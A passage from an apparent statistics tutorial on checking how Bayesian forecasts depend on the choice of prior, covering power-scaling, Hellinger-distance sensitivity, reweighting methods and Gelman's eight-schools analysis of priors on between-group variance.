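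Testing only priors with a equal to b can understate how much the forecast depends on a. In the event example with 20 events, raising a alone from 0.001 to 1 moves the one-year forecast from 0.327 to 0.340, and raising b alone by the same amount lowers it to 0.322. Raising both gives 0.335, because the effects of the extra imaginary event and the extra imaginary year partly cancel out.

Martínez, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the sensitivity to hyperparameters of a Bayesian method to infer selection*, found a much larger joint effect in a method for detecting parts of a genome shaped by natural or artificial selection. The method compares the frequency of each genetic variant across populations, with a beta(a, b) prior on each frequency, and flags markers with unusual differences. The researchers ran it with 54 combinations of a and b. On simulated data with 1,000 markers, the average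 number flagged ranged from 111 to 945. When a and b were far apart, the method flagged almost all the markers. When a and b were equal, the number fell as they increased, and with both at 7,500 the method flagged only 3 of 2,368 markers in a cattle dataset.

That last prior is equivalent to 15,000 imaginary copies of each marker, compared with 200 real copies from each breed. It pulls every frequency towards one half and wipes out the differences between breeds. These priors are strong, but the lesson about design also applies to vague ones, because the effect of a large a depends on the value of b.

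The number of fits in a full grid grows quickly. With five hyperparameters and three values for each, a full grid needs 243 fits, whereas changing one at a time needs 11. Martínez and colleagues took about 15 hours to run the 54 combinations on the cattle data, which they had kept small to limit computing time. A reasonable compromise is to change each prior separately, add two fits in which all the priors are tighter or all are wider, and then run a small grid on any parameters that the forecast adds or multiplies together. The fit with all priors tighter would have revealed the problem at the kiosk.

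Penn's software summarises a grid in a tornado plot, with one bar per hyperparameter showing how far the result moves. The plot ranks hyperparameters by their separate influence, so it can hide joint effects. The software also draws heatmaps.

### Ways to avoid refitting

Several methods save computation by estimating the effect of a new prior without a full refit. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that raises the prior density to a power α. Values below 1 weaken the prior, and values above 1 strengthen it. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α. The software keeps the draws from the original fit and weights each one by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. It normally scales all the priors together, which makes it more likely to catch joint effects like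 the one in the kiosk example. In a hierarchical model, it should scale only the top-level priors, because scaling the group distribution as well would count the change twice.

Power-scaling with ArviZ's default powers, 0.8 and 1.25, changes the prior only slightly. It makes a normal prior about 12% wider or 11% narrower, far less than a factor of ten. Power-scaling also cannot test a uniform prior, because a constant raised to a power is still a constant. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that a result showing no sensitivity applies only to this kind of change.

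Even powers close to 1 can reveal sensitivity to the prior. Raising a gamma(a, b) density to the power α gives a gamma distribution with shape αa − α + 1 and rate αb. For gamma(0.001, 0.001), a power of 0.8 raises the shape to 0.2, and the ten-year forecast after an empty record rises from 0.0002 to 0.036. A power of 1.25 makes the shape negative, so an empty record no longer gives a usable posterior.

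*Variance-based sensitivity of Bayesian inverse problems to the prior distribution* (2023) describes how to rank hyperparameters by their influence, using a single simulation run. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the posterior and can include the prior's width as an input. The trained network can then give results for many priors without a new fit.

### A published check on virus populations

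*Gaussian Process-Based Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Population Trajectories from Gene Genealogies* (Palacios and Minin, 2011) estimates the past size of a virus population from a family tree of sampled viruses. Traced back in time, lines of descent merge faster when the population is small, so the merger dates help to estimate its size. The model treats population size over time as a random curve, and a precision parameter θ controls how smooth the curve is. The base prior for θ is gamma(0.001, 0.001).

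Palacios and Minin ran the check on a tree of 63 hepatitis C viruses collected in Egypt. They kept the rate of the gamma prior at 0.001 and set the shape to 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, which raised the prior mean from 1 to 100. They also tried two extremes, gamma(1, 0.0001) and gamma(0.001, 1). They drew box plots of the posterior of θ under each prior and concluded that the results were fairly robust to the choice of shape.

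The prior shape could hardly have mattered, because in the paper's formula for updating θ, the posterior shape is the prior shape plus half the number of points at which the model evaluates the curve. A tree of 63 viruses has 62 mergers, so the data contribute at least 31, and a prior shape of 0.1 adds no more than 0.3%. The prior rate is added to a quantity that depends on how much the curve varies, so it could matter more if the curve were nearly flat, but only the two extreme priors changed the rate.

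The box plots show only θ, and only for the hepatitis data. Palacios and Minin did not report a similar comparison for their influenza data, or show how the population curve changed under the different gamma priors. They also did not vary the prior on the upper limit of one divided by the population size, although the data cannot identify that limit without outside information. In a separate check, they replaced the random process behind the curve with two others and found that the resulting population histories differed only where the posterior was already very uncertain. This check is closer to a test of a forecast because it compares the quantity of interest.

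### A published check on volleyball forecasts

In *A Bayesian Quest for Finding a Unified Model for Predicting Volleyball Games*, Egidi and Ntzoufras (2019) model the 2017/18 season of Italy's top men's league, with 14 teams and 680 sets. The paper lists all its priors in a table, which makes the check easy to follow. They gave a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1,000,000 to the home advantages, the baseline scoring level and θ, here the factor linking a team's ability to win points to its chance of winning a set. Each team's ability had a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.

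Egidi and Ntzoufras varied the standard deviations of the normal priors on the general parameters and the scale of one log-normal prior. They drew box plots of each parameter, with a red triangle marking the base value. For the team abilities, they replaced the fixed standard deviation with a variance that the model estimates, under inverse-gamma priors with several settings. The estimates barely changed, and they concluded that their results were robust to changes towards vaguer priors.

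The conclusion is fair for the parameters, but the paper's main results are forecasts. Egidi and Ntzoufras predicted the second half of the season from the first, and gave Perugia, the eventual winner, a 75% chance of winning the play-offs. They did not report either forecast under another prior. The mid-season forecast uses only half the matches, so the priors have about twice as much weight in it as in a fit to the whole season.

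The check always set the inverse-gamma shape and rate equal to each other, so it did not test the effect of varying them separately. Egidi and Ntzoufras also did not report changing the priors on θ and the team abilities at the same time, although the model multiplies the two together to get the chance of winning a set.

One base prior was fairly narrow, a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the parameter that sets how often a set goes to extra points. The parameter's posterior mean is 2.12, with a standard deviation of 0.13. By the precision formula, a much wider prior would raise that mean by about 0.04 and lower the model's probability of extra points from 10.7% to 10.4%.

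## How large a change counts as meaningful?

A much wider prior would lower the volleyball model's chance of extra points from 10.7% to 10.4%, a change few users of the forecast would notice. Many comparisons are harder to judge, and analysts usually do it by eye. In *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, Roos, Martins and colleagues (2013) object that analysts have no standard way to judge the differences and claim robustness when the posteriors "subjectively do not differ much".

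### Four yardsticks

The table applies four yardsticks to the 50-year event records from the previous section, treated here as flood records. The first two rows replace a gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior with gamma(1, 1), and the last row replaces it with gamma(0.01, 0.01). The Monte Carlo error is for 10,000 independent draws. The forecast's own uncertainty is the posterior standard deviation of the chance of a flood. The last column assumes that a town puts up a barrier if the forecast exceeds 25%.

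| Record and forecast | Before and after | Shift ÷ Monte Carlo error | Shift ÷ own uncertainty | Percentage change | Decision reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 floods, next year | 0.327 → 0.335 | 13 | 0.13 | +2% | No |
| 1 flood, next ten years | 0.167 → 0.301 | 95 | 0.95 | +80% | Yes |
| No floods, next ten years | 0.0002 → 0.002 | 31 | 0.31 | +900% | No |

A shift smaller than the Monte Carlo error is no evidence that the prior matters. As a guide, Kallioinen and colleagues draw lines two Monte Carlo standard errors either side of the base result. An analyst comparing two separate simulations of equal precision should allow for the error in both, which makes the standard error of the difference about 1.4 times as large. All three shifts in the table easily exceed this threshold. Four times as many draws would halve the standard error, making the same shifts twice as large relative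 to it. This test can therefore show that a difference is real, but not that it is large enough to matter.

Dividing the shift by the forecast's standard deviation is more useful. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations is small compared with the uncertainty already in the forecast, while a shift of 0.95 is not. But this measure can make a large shift look small when the forecast is very uncertain, and the standard deviation itself depends on the prior. In the last row, it is 0.005 under the first prior and 0.017 under the second, so the same shift is 0.31 or 0.10 standard deviations depending on which one the analyst uses.

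Depaoli and van de Schoot (2017), in *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics*, offer a ten-point checklist for Bayesian analysis, with advice on "when to worry" about each point. Course slides from Utrecht University (2023) list understanding the influence of priors as one of its four parts. A simple way to put a number on that influence is the percentage change from the base result:

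100 × (new result − base result) ÷ base result

Measuring the change as a percentage works for a quantity well away from zero, such as the kiosk's sales, but not for one near zero. With the empty record, a rise of 0.16 percentage points in the chance of a flood is a 900% change. If the analyst reports the chance of no flood instead, it falls from 99.98% to 99.82%, a change of 0.16%. An estimated treatment effect that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 changes by 200%, even if its standard error is 0.5, and if the base result is exactly zero, the percentage is undefined. The percentage also depends on where the scale's zero is. A forecast that moves from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius changes by 10%, but in Fahrenheit it moves from 50 to 51.8, a change of 3.6%.

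The fourth yardstick is whether the decision changes. It is closest to what the user of a forecast cares about, but it depends on how near the base forecast is to the action level. Suppose a barrier for the coming year costs 33,000 and would prevent a loss of 100,000, so the town should hire it when the chance of a flood exceeds 33%. After 20 floods, the two priors give 32.7% and 33.5%, so the decision reverses. But the expected loss without a barrier is 32,700 or 33,500, against 33,000 with it, so choosing by the wrong prior costs at most about 500. After one flood, with a barrier that costs 25,000 for ten years, the wrong choice costs 5,100 or 8,300, depending on which prior is right. When the costs are known, the expected cost of acting on the wrong prior is a better measure than whether the decision reverses.

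Penn uses the invented cancer trial in the bayprior package to test whether changing the prior would reverse the decision. The prior for the response rate, pooled from two experts, has a mean of 36%, and 18 of the first 40 patients respond. When Penn varies the prior's hyperparameters over a grid, the posterior mean ranges from 33% to 52%, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% ranges from 0.71 to 1. Penn finds no reversal because the posterior mean stays above 30% across the grid.

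That is correct for a rule based on the mean. Penn also claims that the probability never comes near a level that would change a regulator's decision, which is harder to accept. Under the pooled prior, the probability is about 0.97. A regulator who required 0.95 would accept the drug under that prior and reject it at the grid's lower end. The check can show whether the decision is stable only after someone states the decision rule.

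### Why fix the threshold beforehand?

Fixing the required probability before the first fit prevents analysts from choosing it to get the result they prefer. An analyst who has already seen the range from 0.71 to 1 can choose 0.5 and call the trial robust, or choose 0.95 and call it fragile, and either threshold is defensible on its own.

Penn's example uses a related test for conflict between the prior and the data. The test calculates how often the prior would predict data at least as surprising as the actual data, and Penn decided in advance that a result below 5% would count as conflict. The pooled prior gave 50%. The sceptical prior gave 2.6%, and Penn reported the conflict instead of adjusting the prior, because that prior was a deliberate stress test. Changing a prior so that it passes also undermines the threshold, and Kallioinen and colleagues warn against tuning priors repeatedly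 until the warnings disappear.

The threshold for a meaningful change should depend on how the forecast will be used. For a 30-degree day, the kiosk's two priors gave forecasts of 34.3 and 39.9 crates. If the supplier delivers only pallets of ten, the manager orders 40 crates under either prior. If the supplier delivers pallets of five, the manager orders 35 or 40, depending on the prior. The manager can specify the pallet size before anyone fits a model.

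A threshold is of little use unless the analyst fixes the set of alternative priors, because a sufficiently extreme prior will move any forecast past the threshold. Formal measures address this by comparing the change in the posterior with the size of the change in the prior.

### The Hellinger distance

Roos and colleagues measure both changes with the Hellinger distance. For two densities p and q, it is

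H(p, q) = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

The integral is 1 if the two densities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap, so H runs from 0 to 1. H is the same whether the analyst writes the densities for a quantity, its logarithm or its square root.

To make the values easier to interpret, Roos and colleagues find two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that are the same distance apart. If their centres differ by μ, then √(p(x) q(x)) is a normal curve centred halfway between them, multiplied by exp(−μ²/8). The integral is therefore exp(−μ²/8), and solving for μ gives

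μ(h) = √(−8 ln(1 − h²))

A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of 0.28 standard deviations, and a distance of 0.5 to a shift of 1.52. For distances below about 0.5, the shift in standard deviations is roughly 2.83 times the distance.

Their measure of sensitivity is a ratio:

sensitivity = H(new posterior, base posterior) ÷ H(new prior, base prior)

The method searches 400 directions around the base hyperparameters for new priors that all lie 0.00354 from the base prior, a distance equivalent to shifting a normal distribution by 0.01 standard deviations. It then reports the largest ratio of the change in the posterior to the change in the prior. The model doesn't need to be refitted, because the new posterior is proportional to the base posterior multiplied by the new prior and divided by the base prior.

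A ratio of 0.5 means the posteriors differ about half as much as the priors, and a ratio of 1 means the data have not reduced the difference. For a normal prior and normal errors, moving the prior's centre gives a ratio equal to the square root of the prior's share of the total precision. This ratio is about 0.1 when the prior is ten times as wide as the error.

In the flood records, the data can remove almost all of the difference between two priors or none of it. The priors gamma(0.001, 0.001) and gamma(0.01, 0.01) have a Hellinger distance of 0.65, the same as two normal curves 2.1 standard deviations apart, although they look almost interchangeable. After 20 floods, the distance between the posteriors is only 0.0004. After 50 years without a flood, it is still 0.65, so the ratio of posterior distance to prior distance is 1.00.

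The ratio can also exceed 1, which Roos and colleagues call super-sensitivity. Conflict between the prior and the data can cause this. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data give an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1. Increasing the prior's standard deviation by 1% changes the prior about as much as shifting its mean by 0.014 standard deviations. The posterior mean moves from 2.00 to 2.02, or 0.028 posterior standard deviations, so the posterior changes about twice as much as the prior.

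Roos and colleagues estimated how smoothly the monthly trend moved in data on car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain. The sensitivity of this estimate was 0.48 with all 192 months and 0.71 with only the last 96. They also modelled lip cancer in 56 Scottish counties, with one term for variation that neighbouring counties share and another for variation specific to each county. With either term alone, the sensitivity of its precision was between 0.24 and 0.27. With both terms, it was 0.36 for the shared variation and 1.57 for the county-specific variation. They concluded that the model had more parameters than the data could identify, which a check on the overall fit could easily have missed.

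The ratio is a limited measure for forecasts. It describes very small changes within one family of distributions, and the paper's examples apply it to one parameter at a time. As in the kiosk example, a parameter can change while the forecast stays the same.

### Distance from a reference posterior

Ott, Plummer and Roos (2021), in *How vague is vague?*, add a fixed benchmark. They study meta-analyses, which combine trials whose true effects may vary, and compare each prior on that variation with a Jeffreys prior, which they regard as minimally informative for the model and data. They measure the Hellinger distance between the posteriors under the two priors and record whether the chosen prior favours less or more variation than the benchmark does.

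The same prior can influence the results from one dataset and barely affect those from another. Across four priors, the distances for the average effect ranged from 0.04 to 0.14 in four trials of ear acupuncture for cocaine dependence, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 in 22 trials on respiratory infections.

The acupuncture data also show why a single distance can mislead. Under a prior uniform from 0 to 100, the posterior for the effect in a new trial had a Hellinger distance of only 0.07 from the benchmark, which corresponds to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations and an overlap of 92%. Both medians were 0.14, but the 95% interval was 44% wider, running from −2.33 to 2.71 compared with −1.56 to 1.95 under the benchmark. Hellinger distance gives little weight to the tails, where the two forecasts differed most, so a user who cares about extreme outcomes should compare the intervals.

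Ott and colleagues stress that a small distance from the benchmark is not evidence that a prior is appropriate. A good prior based on earlier trials might be far from the benchmark.

### Power-scaling

Power-scaling, which the previous section introduced as a way to avoid refitting, comes with a default threshold. The algorithm of Kallioinen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Fit the model once and keep the posterior draws.
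2. Choose a power α close to 1, and give each draw a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1. The likelihood cancels, because it is the same in the old and new posteriors.
3. Smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to them. This step also produces a warning when a few draws dominate the result.
4. Calculate the cumulative distribution of the weighted draws and its distance from that of the unweighted draws. The distance, called the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 to 1.
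5. Do this for α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01, average the two distances, and divide by log₂(1.01). The result is the distance per doubling of α.
6. Repeat the calculation with the likelihood in place of the prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 or more as a reasonable sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, that corresponds to a shift in the mean of more than about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. They advise analysts to adjust the threshold to suit what counts as a meaningful change in their own model.

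An analyst who cares about one number can skip the distance. The rate at which the posterior mean of any quantity changes, per doubling of α, is

ln 2 × posterior covariance between the quantity and the log of the prior density

The quantity can be the forecast itself, so a few lines of code and the existing draws are enough to estimate its local sensitivity.

Comparing the prior and likelihood scores helps to identify the cause of the sensitivity. High scores for both suggest that the prior and the data conflict. In the body-fat example, the wrist coefficient scored 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, and the prior score fell to 0.00 after the rescaling that moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. A high prior score with a low likelihood score suggests that the data are weak. Kallioinen and colleagues found this pattern for most coefficients when they predicted counterfeit banknotes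 from six measurements. The measurements separate the real notes from the fakes perfectly, so the data do not limit how large the coefficients can be, and changing the prior cannot remove the sensitivity.

Kallioinen and colleagues connect the score to predictions in a study of crime rates in 47 US states in 1960. They used 15 predictors and put a prior on R², the share of the variation that the model explains. They tried beta(3, 7) and beta(0.45, 1.05), which both have a mean of 0.3, but the first is much more concentrated.

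| Prior on R² | Prior sensitivity score | Posterior median of R² | Predictive score for left-out states (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta(3, 7) | 0.17 | 0.42 | −326.7 |
| beta(0.45, 1.05) | 0.02 | 0.72 | −318.9 |

The first prior scored more than three times the threshold, so the first fit alone was enough to reveal a possible problem. The model with that prior also predicted left-out states less well, but this evidence is only suggestive because each predictive score has a standard error of 4.4.

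A forecast can be insensitive to the prior even when the model's parameters have high sensitivity scores. In a model of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash, Kallioinen and colleagues found that predictions for about 20 milliseconds after the impact were sensitive to the prior. Doubling the width of one prior removed that sensitivity, although all four parameters they checked still had scores between 0.12 and 0.35.

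Low scores can also give false reassurance. Using data from a trial of a treatment for ear infections in 50 children, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately fitted a model with an unreasonable gamma(9, 0.5) prior on the precision of the differences between children. The precision had a high score, but the treatment effects did not, even though they also changed when the model was fitted with other priors.

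In the birth data from the section on when the data outweigh the prior, the local check and the tenfold check give very different results. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated difference in the proportion of girls falls at a rate of about 0.5 points per doubling of α. That is 0.16 posterior standard deviations, roughly half the shift that corresponds to the default threshold. An analyst relying on that threshold would pass the forecast, although a prior ten times narrower cuts the estimate from 7.2 points to 0.67.

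### Two blind spots of the power method

The sensitivity score does not detect the influence of a uniform prior's limits. As the previous section noted, a constant density raised to a power is still constant, so every draw gets the same weight and the score is exactly zero.

The upper limit of a uniform prior may decide the forecast, but power-scaling does not detect this. After 50 years without a flood, a uniform prior on the yearly rate from 0 to 0.01 gives a 4.4% chance of a flood in the next ten years, while an upper limit of 0.1 gives 16.3%. Power-scaling gives a score of zero in both cases, because raising a constant density to a power leaves the prior unchanged. Flat improper priors also score zero, which is why Kallioinen and colleagues replaced their software's default flat priors with normal ones before they checked the body-fat model. If a prior has a cut-off and a sloping density,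 such as a normal distribution restricted to values below 10, power-scaling changes the density but not the cut-off.

The other blind spot affects gamma priors with tiny parameters. Raising gamma(0.001, 0.001) to the power 1.25 gives it a negative shape, −0.249. The density then behaves like λ^(−1.249) near zero, so its integral is infinite and the new prior is improper. Any power above about 1.001 does the same, including the 1.01 in the algorithm.

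The posterior is still proper if the record contains at least one flood. If there are no floods, the posterior does not exist, but a computer can still calculate weights for a finite set of draws. The average weight then has no finite true value, and the analyst has to rely on the Pareto step for a warning.

The result also depends on the scale on which the analyst writes the density. Changing the scale multiplies the density by a factor, as it did for Jeffreys's rule, and raising the density to a power raises that factor to the same power. The next table starts from one prior, gamma(0.001, 0.001) on a precision τ, and converts each result back to τ.

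| Scale of the density | Power 0.8 | Power 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision τ | gamma(0.2008, 0.0008) | improper (shape −0.249) |
| Logarithm of τ | gamma(0.0008, 0.0008) | gamma(0.00125, 0.00125) |
| Standard deviation, 1/√τ | improper (shape −0.099) | gamma(0.126, 0.00125) |

The three rows describe the same prior belief, but the power method turns them into different priors. A power below 1 is supposed to weaken a prior, yet it gives a proper distribution on the first scale and an improper one on the third. When the record contains no events, a power of 0.8 raises the ten-year forecast from 0.0002 to 0.036 if the analyst writes the density for the event rate, but lowers it to 0.00015 if the analyst writes it for the logarithm of the rate.

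A uniform prior on a standard deviation is not flat on the log scale, so changing to that scale can make the prior respond to the power. The first blind spot remains because the upper limit does not change. Refitting the model with a different limit, or with a different shape and rate, addresses both problems directly.

### Searching a whole set of priors

All the measures so far compare a base prior with a few others or with its close neighbours. *Posterior Manifolds over Prior Parameter Regions* (Jacobi, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) points out that analysts often compare only two or three settings, usually chosen without regard to how the result varies between them. It proposes mapping a result over a whole region of hyperparameters.

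Their simplest example has three trials, two of them successes, with a beta(a, b) prior on the success rate and values of a and b from 0.1 to 10. The posterior variance is

(a + 2)(b + 1) ÷ [(a + b + 3)² (a + b + 4)]

With b fixed at 10, the variance rises from 0.0095 at a = 0.1 to 0.0127, an increase of about a third, then falls to 0.0104 at a = 10. An analyst who tried only the two end values would call the variance stable across a hundredfold change in a. With b fixed at 0.1, the variance falls steadily as a increases, so the effect of a depends on b.

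Most models have no such formula. Jacobi and colleagues therefore fit the model at selected points and use a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth surface through those points and estimates the uncertainty between them. They use that uncertainty to choose the next point. Each point still needs a full simulation, but the method needs fewer points than a fine grid. In a model of household food demand, they found that the results depended considerably on priors that theory had not suggested would matter.

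Other methods aim to reuse simulations. Let r be the new prior density divided by the base prior density at a given draw. Weighting each draw by r turns draws from the base posterior into an estimate of any forecast under the new prior:

new forecast ≈ sum of (forecast for each draw × r) ÷ sum of r

Buta and Doss (2011), in *Computational Approaches for Empirical Bayes Methods and Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis*, explain that this fails when the two priors differ greatly, because a few draws then have enormous weights and dominate both sums. They instead run simulations at several hyperparameter settings, pool the draws, and weight each one against the whole mixture of priors, which lets them estimate results for every setting in a continuous range. The computation for each new setting grows with the number of pooled draws, so they use a long first simulation to estimate the constants needed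 to combine the samples and a shorter second one to estimate the results.

Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, uses the same ratio to calculate the Hellinger distance between two posteriors from a single set of draws:

H² = 1 − (average of √r) ÷ √(average of r)

The formula holds because the average of r over the base posterior equals the ratio of the normalising constants in Bayes' rule, which are the only unknown parts of the two posteriors. Sugasawa presents it as an advance on methods that need density estimates or importance sampling (reweighting draws). It avoids density estimates, but it uses the same average of r that Buta and Doss found unstable, so very different priors remain a problem.

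The problem is smaller if, as Sugasawa advises, an analyst uses a wide base prior and compares it with narrower ones, because draws from the wide fit are more likely to cover the values that a narrower prior favours. In a model of tumours in 71 groups of rats, this approach showed strong sensitivity with gamma priors on the two parameters of a beta distribution, but little with gamma priors on two other parameters that control its mean and spread.

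The same approach partly solves the problem with uniform limits. Lowering the limit of a uniform prior from 100 to 50 gives r = 2 for draws below 50 and r = 0 for the rest. If P is the base posterior probability below 50, the formula reduces to H² = 1 − √P. With P = 95%, the distance H is 0.16, equivalent to a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. Raising the limit to 200 requires a new fit, because no draws lie above 100.

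In *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026) search for the worst prior in a continuous set. Their measure, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the slopes of two log densities. If only the prior changes, the likelihood contributes the same slope to both posteriors and cancels. One set of draws from the base posterior is enough to evaluate any candidate prior.

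For a gamma prior on an event rate λ, the slope of the log density is (a − 1)/λ − b. If the hyperparameters change by Δa and Δb, the measure is the average of (Δa/λ − Δb)². This function is convex in Δa and Δb, so its largest value over a rectangular range of settings lies at a corner. The same holds for normal and beta priors when the analyst writes the hyperparameters in a suitable form. A computer can therefore evaluate the corners instead of searching the whole region.

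Odnoblyudova and colleagues tested the method on 62 June temperatures from Kilpisjärvi in Finland, using a model with seven parameters and 14 hyperparameters that predicts each year from the previous five. Giving each hyperparameter a range produces 16,384 corners, but only 28 need checking when the priors are independent. Sampling the base posterior took about 15 seconds, and a general-purpose search took about as long. Checking all the corners was about 500 times faster than sampling, and checking 28 was about 1,000 times faster. The worst prior was much more concentrated than the base prior and had a different centre, yet the predicted temperatures barely changed.

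They concluded that the predictions were robust to plausible changes in the prior. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the prior that changes the parameters most may not be the one that changes the forecast most. Searching for the largest change in the forecast would settle the question, but it would require either repeated simulation or reweighting, which has the instability that Buta and Doss describe.

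The Fisher divergence also has some of the power method's weaknesses. The log density of a uniform prior has a slope of zero, so the divergence between two uniform priors with different limits would be zero. Odnoblyudova and colleagues rule out such comparisons by requiring all the posteriors to cover the same range of values. The divergence also depends on the scale. In the flood example, the average of the term Δa²/λ² is infinite after one flood or none, but on the logarithmic scale the term becomes Δa², which is always finite. Odnoblyudova and colleagues suggest using the scale on which the simulation ran, though they found that another scale sometimes works better.

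## Why do vague priors on the variation between groups change the result?

The choice of scale matters for priors as well as for measures of sensitivity, and it matters most for the prior on the spread between groups in a hierarchical model. The ten-hospital example showed that this prior can keep its influence however large the dataset. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) showed that a popular vague prior for this spread is far from neutral, and much of the later advice starts from that paper.

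### What the spread controls

Gelman's main example comes from eight American schools that each ran an experiment on coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which is scored from 200 to 800. The estimated gains from coaching were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors of 15, 10, 16, 11, 9, 11, 10 and 18 points respectively.

In the hierarchical model, each school's true effect has a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation ω (omega), which is the spread between schools. Each school's estimate is its true effect plus a normal error with standard deviation s, the school's standard error. The variances add, so the estimate has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance ω² + s².

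If ω is known, the precision formula gives the effect in each school, with the common mean as the prior mean. The weight on the common mean is s²/(s² + ω²). With ω = 0, all schools have the same effect and the model pools their data completely. As ω grows, the estimate for each school approaches its raw estimate.

The forecast for a ninth school depends on ω even more directly. The new school has no data, so its effect has a normal distribution with variance ω² plus the variance of the estimated mean. The table shows both consequences, with a flat prior on μ. The second column gives the likelihood of each value of ω, averaged over μ, as a fraction of the likelihood at ω = 0.

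| Spread ω (points) | Relative likelihood | Estimated effect in the school with a raw gain of 28 | Chance that the effect in a ninth school exceeds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 8.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9.9 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 14.2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 21.0 | 30% |

The data are compatible with any spread from zero to about ten points, and the forecast in the last column changes by a factor of more than 100 over that range. The Bayesian forecast averages over the range, and the prior on ω supplies the weights.

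### Why the data never rule out zero

Sampling error alone would, on average, make the eight estimates differ at least as much as they do, so the likelihood is highest at ω = 0. Even when group estimates differ by much more than this, the likelihood at ω = 0 is small but never zero, because chance could always explain the differences.

Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) explain in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* why an inverse-gamma prior suits a measurement variance but not a variance between groups. If two measurements of the same object differ, their error variance cannot be zero. But group effects are not observed directly, so their estimates can differ even if the variance between groups is zero.

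A prior that is flat on the logarithm of ω gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1 to 1, from 0.01 to 0.1, from 0.001 to 0.01, and so on without end. Because the likelihood is practically the same in all of these ranges, their total posterior weight is infinite. An analyst can set a lower limit on ω, but the answer then depends on that limit.

The gamma(ε, ε) prior on the precision 1/ω² has the same defect in a less visible form. Written as a density for ω, it is proportional to

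ω^(−1−2ε) × e^(−ε/ω²)

When ε is tiny, the first factor is almost 1/ω, which is flat in log ω. The second factor is close to 1 when the spread ω is large and drops quickly to zero once ω falls below about √ε, so √ε acts as a soft lower limit on the spread. The next table gives the posterior probability, from the eight-school data, that the spread is below one point.

| Lower limit (points) | Prior flat on log ω above the limit | Gamma(ε, ε) prior with √ε equal to the limit |
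|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% (ε = 0.01) |
| 0.01 | 69% | 67% (ε = 0.0001) |
| 0.001 | 77% | 76% (ε = 0.000001) |

The familiar gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior gives 60%. Making ε smaller in a gamma(ε, ε) prior to make it vaguer pushes the posterior towards complete pooling, and in the limit all the probability is on zero variation between groups. Gelman states formally that this prior has no proper limiting posterior as ε shrinks, so an analyst cannot pick a small value and assume that the choice doesn't matter.

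The soft limit is also in the units of the data. A floor of 0.03 is negligible for test scores, but it is not far below the spread of 0.1 that may be realistic when the effects are log odds ratios.

The gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior spread partly through software. Gelman notes that the examples distributed with BUGS used 0.001 for both parameters. The BUGS Book warns that its advice on priors for the precision of observed quantities does not carry over to the variance between groups. The argument that this prior carries only as much information as 0.002 observations also fails here, because those would be observations of the group effects, which are not observed directly.

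The inverse-gamma prior became common partly because it is convenient. Simulation programs often update one quantity at a time while holding the others fixed. With an inverse-gamma prior, the distribution of the variance at that step is also inverse-gamma, which is easy to draw from. Gelman showed that a wider family of priors is just as convenient. If the program writes each group's effect as the product of a shared factor with a normal prior and a group-specific factor whose variance has an inverse-gamma prior, the steps stay as simple but the prior on ω is different.

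### Why a uniform prior needs three groups

A uniform prior on ω itself causes no problem near zero, because the range from 0 to 1 has a finite length. Any problem comes from very large values of ω, where the density of each group's estimate shrinks like 1/ω. Averaging over the unknown mean multiplies the likelihood by a factor proportional to ω, so with J groups the likelihood falls like 1/ω^(J−1).

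With two groups, the likelihood of ω, the standard deviation between groups, falls like 1/ω when ω is large. The area under that curve is infinite, so a uniform prior on ω with no upper limit gives an improper posterior. If the prior has an upper limit, the estimate of ω grows with that limit. With three groups, the likelihood falls like 1/ω² and the area is finite, so once the limit is high enough, raising it further makes almost no difference. In the eight schools data, only about 0.04% of the posterior lies above 50 points, so limits of 100 and 1,000 give practically the same result.

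A uniform prior on the variance ω² gives more weight to large values of ω, because it is equivalent to a prior density proportional to ω on the between-group standard deviation ω. It needs at least four groups to give a proper posterior, and Gelman does not recommend it.

The uniform prior on ω is known to have a tendency to overestimate ω. Suppose the true spreads came from a uniform distribution between 0 and A. An analyst who used that distribution as the prior would be right on average. An analyst who used a uniform prior with no upper limit would also average over values above A for every dataset, so their estimates would be too high on average. Röver and colleagues consider overestimation the less harmful error because it leads to wider intervals and less pooling.

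### Eight schools under four priors

Gelman plotted histograms of the eight-school model's results under three priors, which were uniform on ω, inverse-gamma(1, 1) on ω² and inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on ω². The figures below come from numerical integration of the same model. The last row uses a half-Cauchy prior, which Gelman proposed for smaller datasets.

| Prior | Median spread (points) | Chance that the spread exceeds 10 | Estimated effect in the school with a raw gain of 28 | Chance that the effect in a ninth school exceeds 20 points |
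|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on ω | 5.2 | 21% | 11.4 | 8% |
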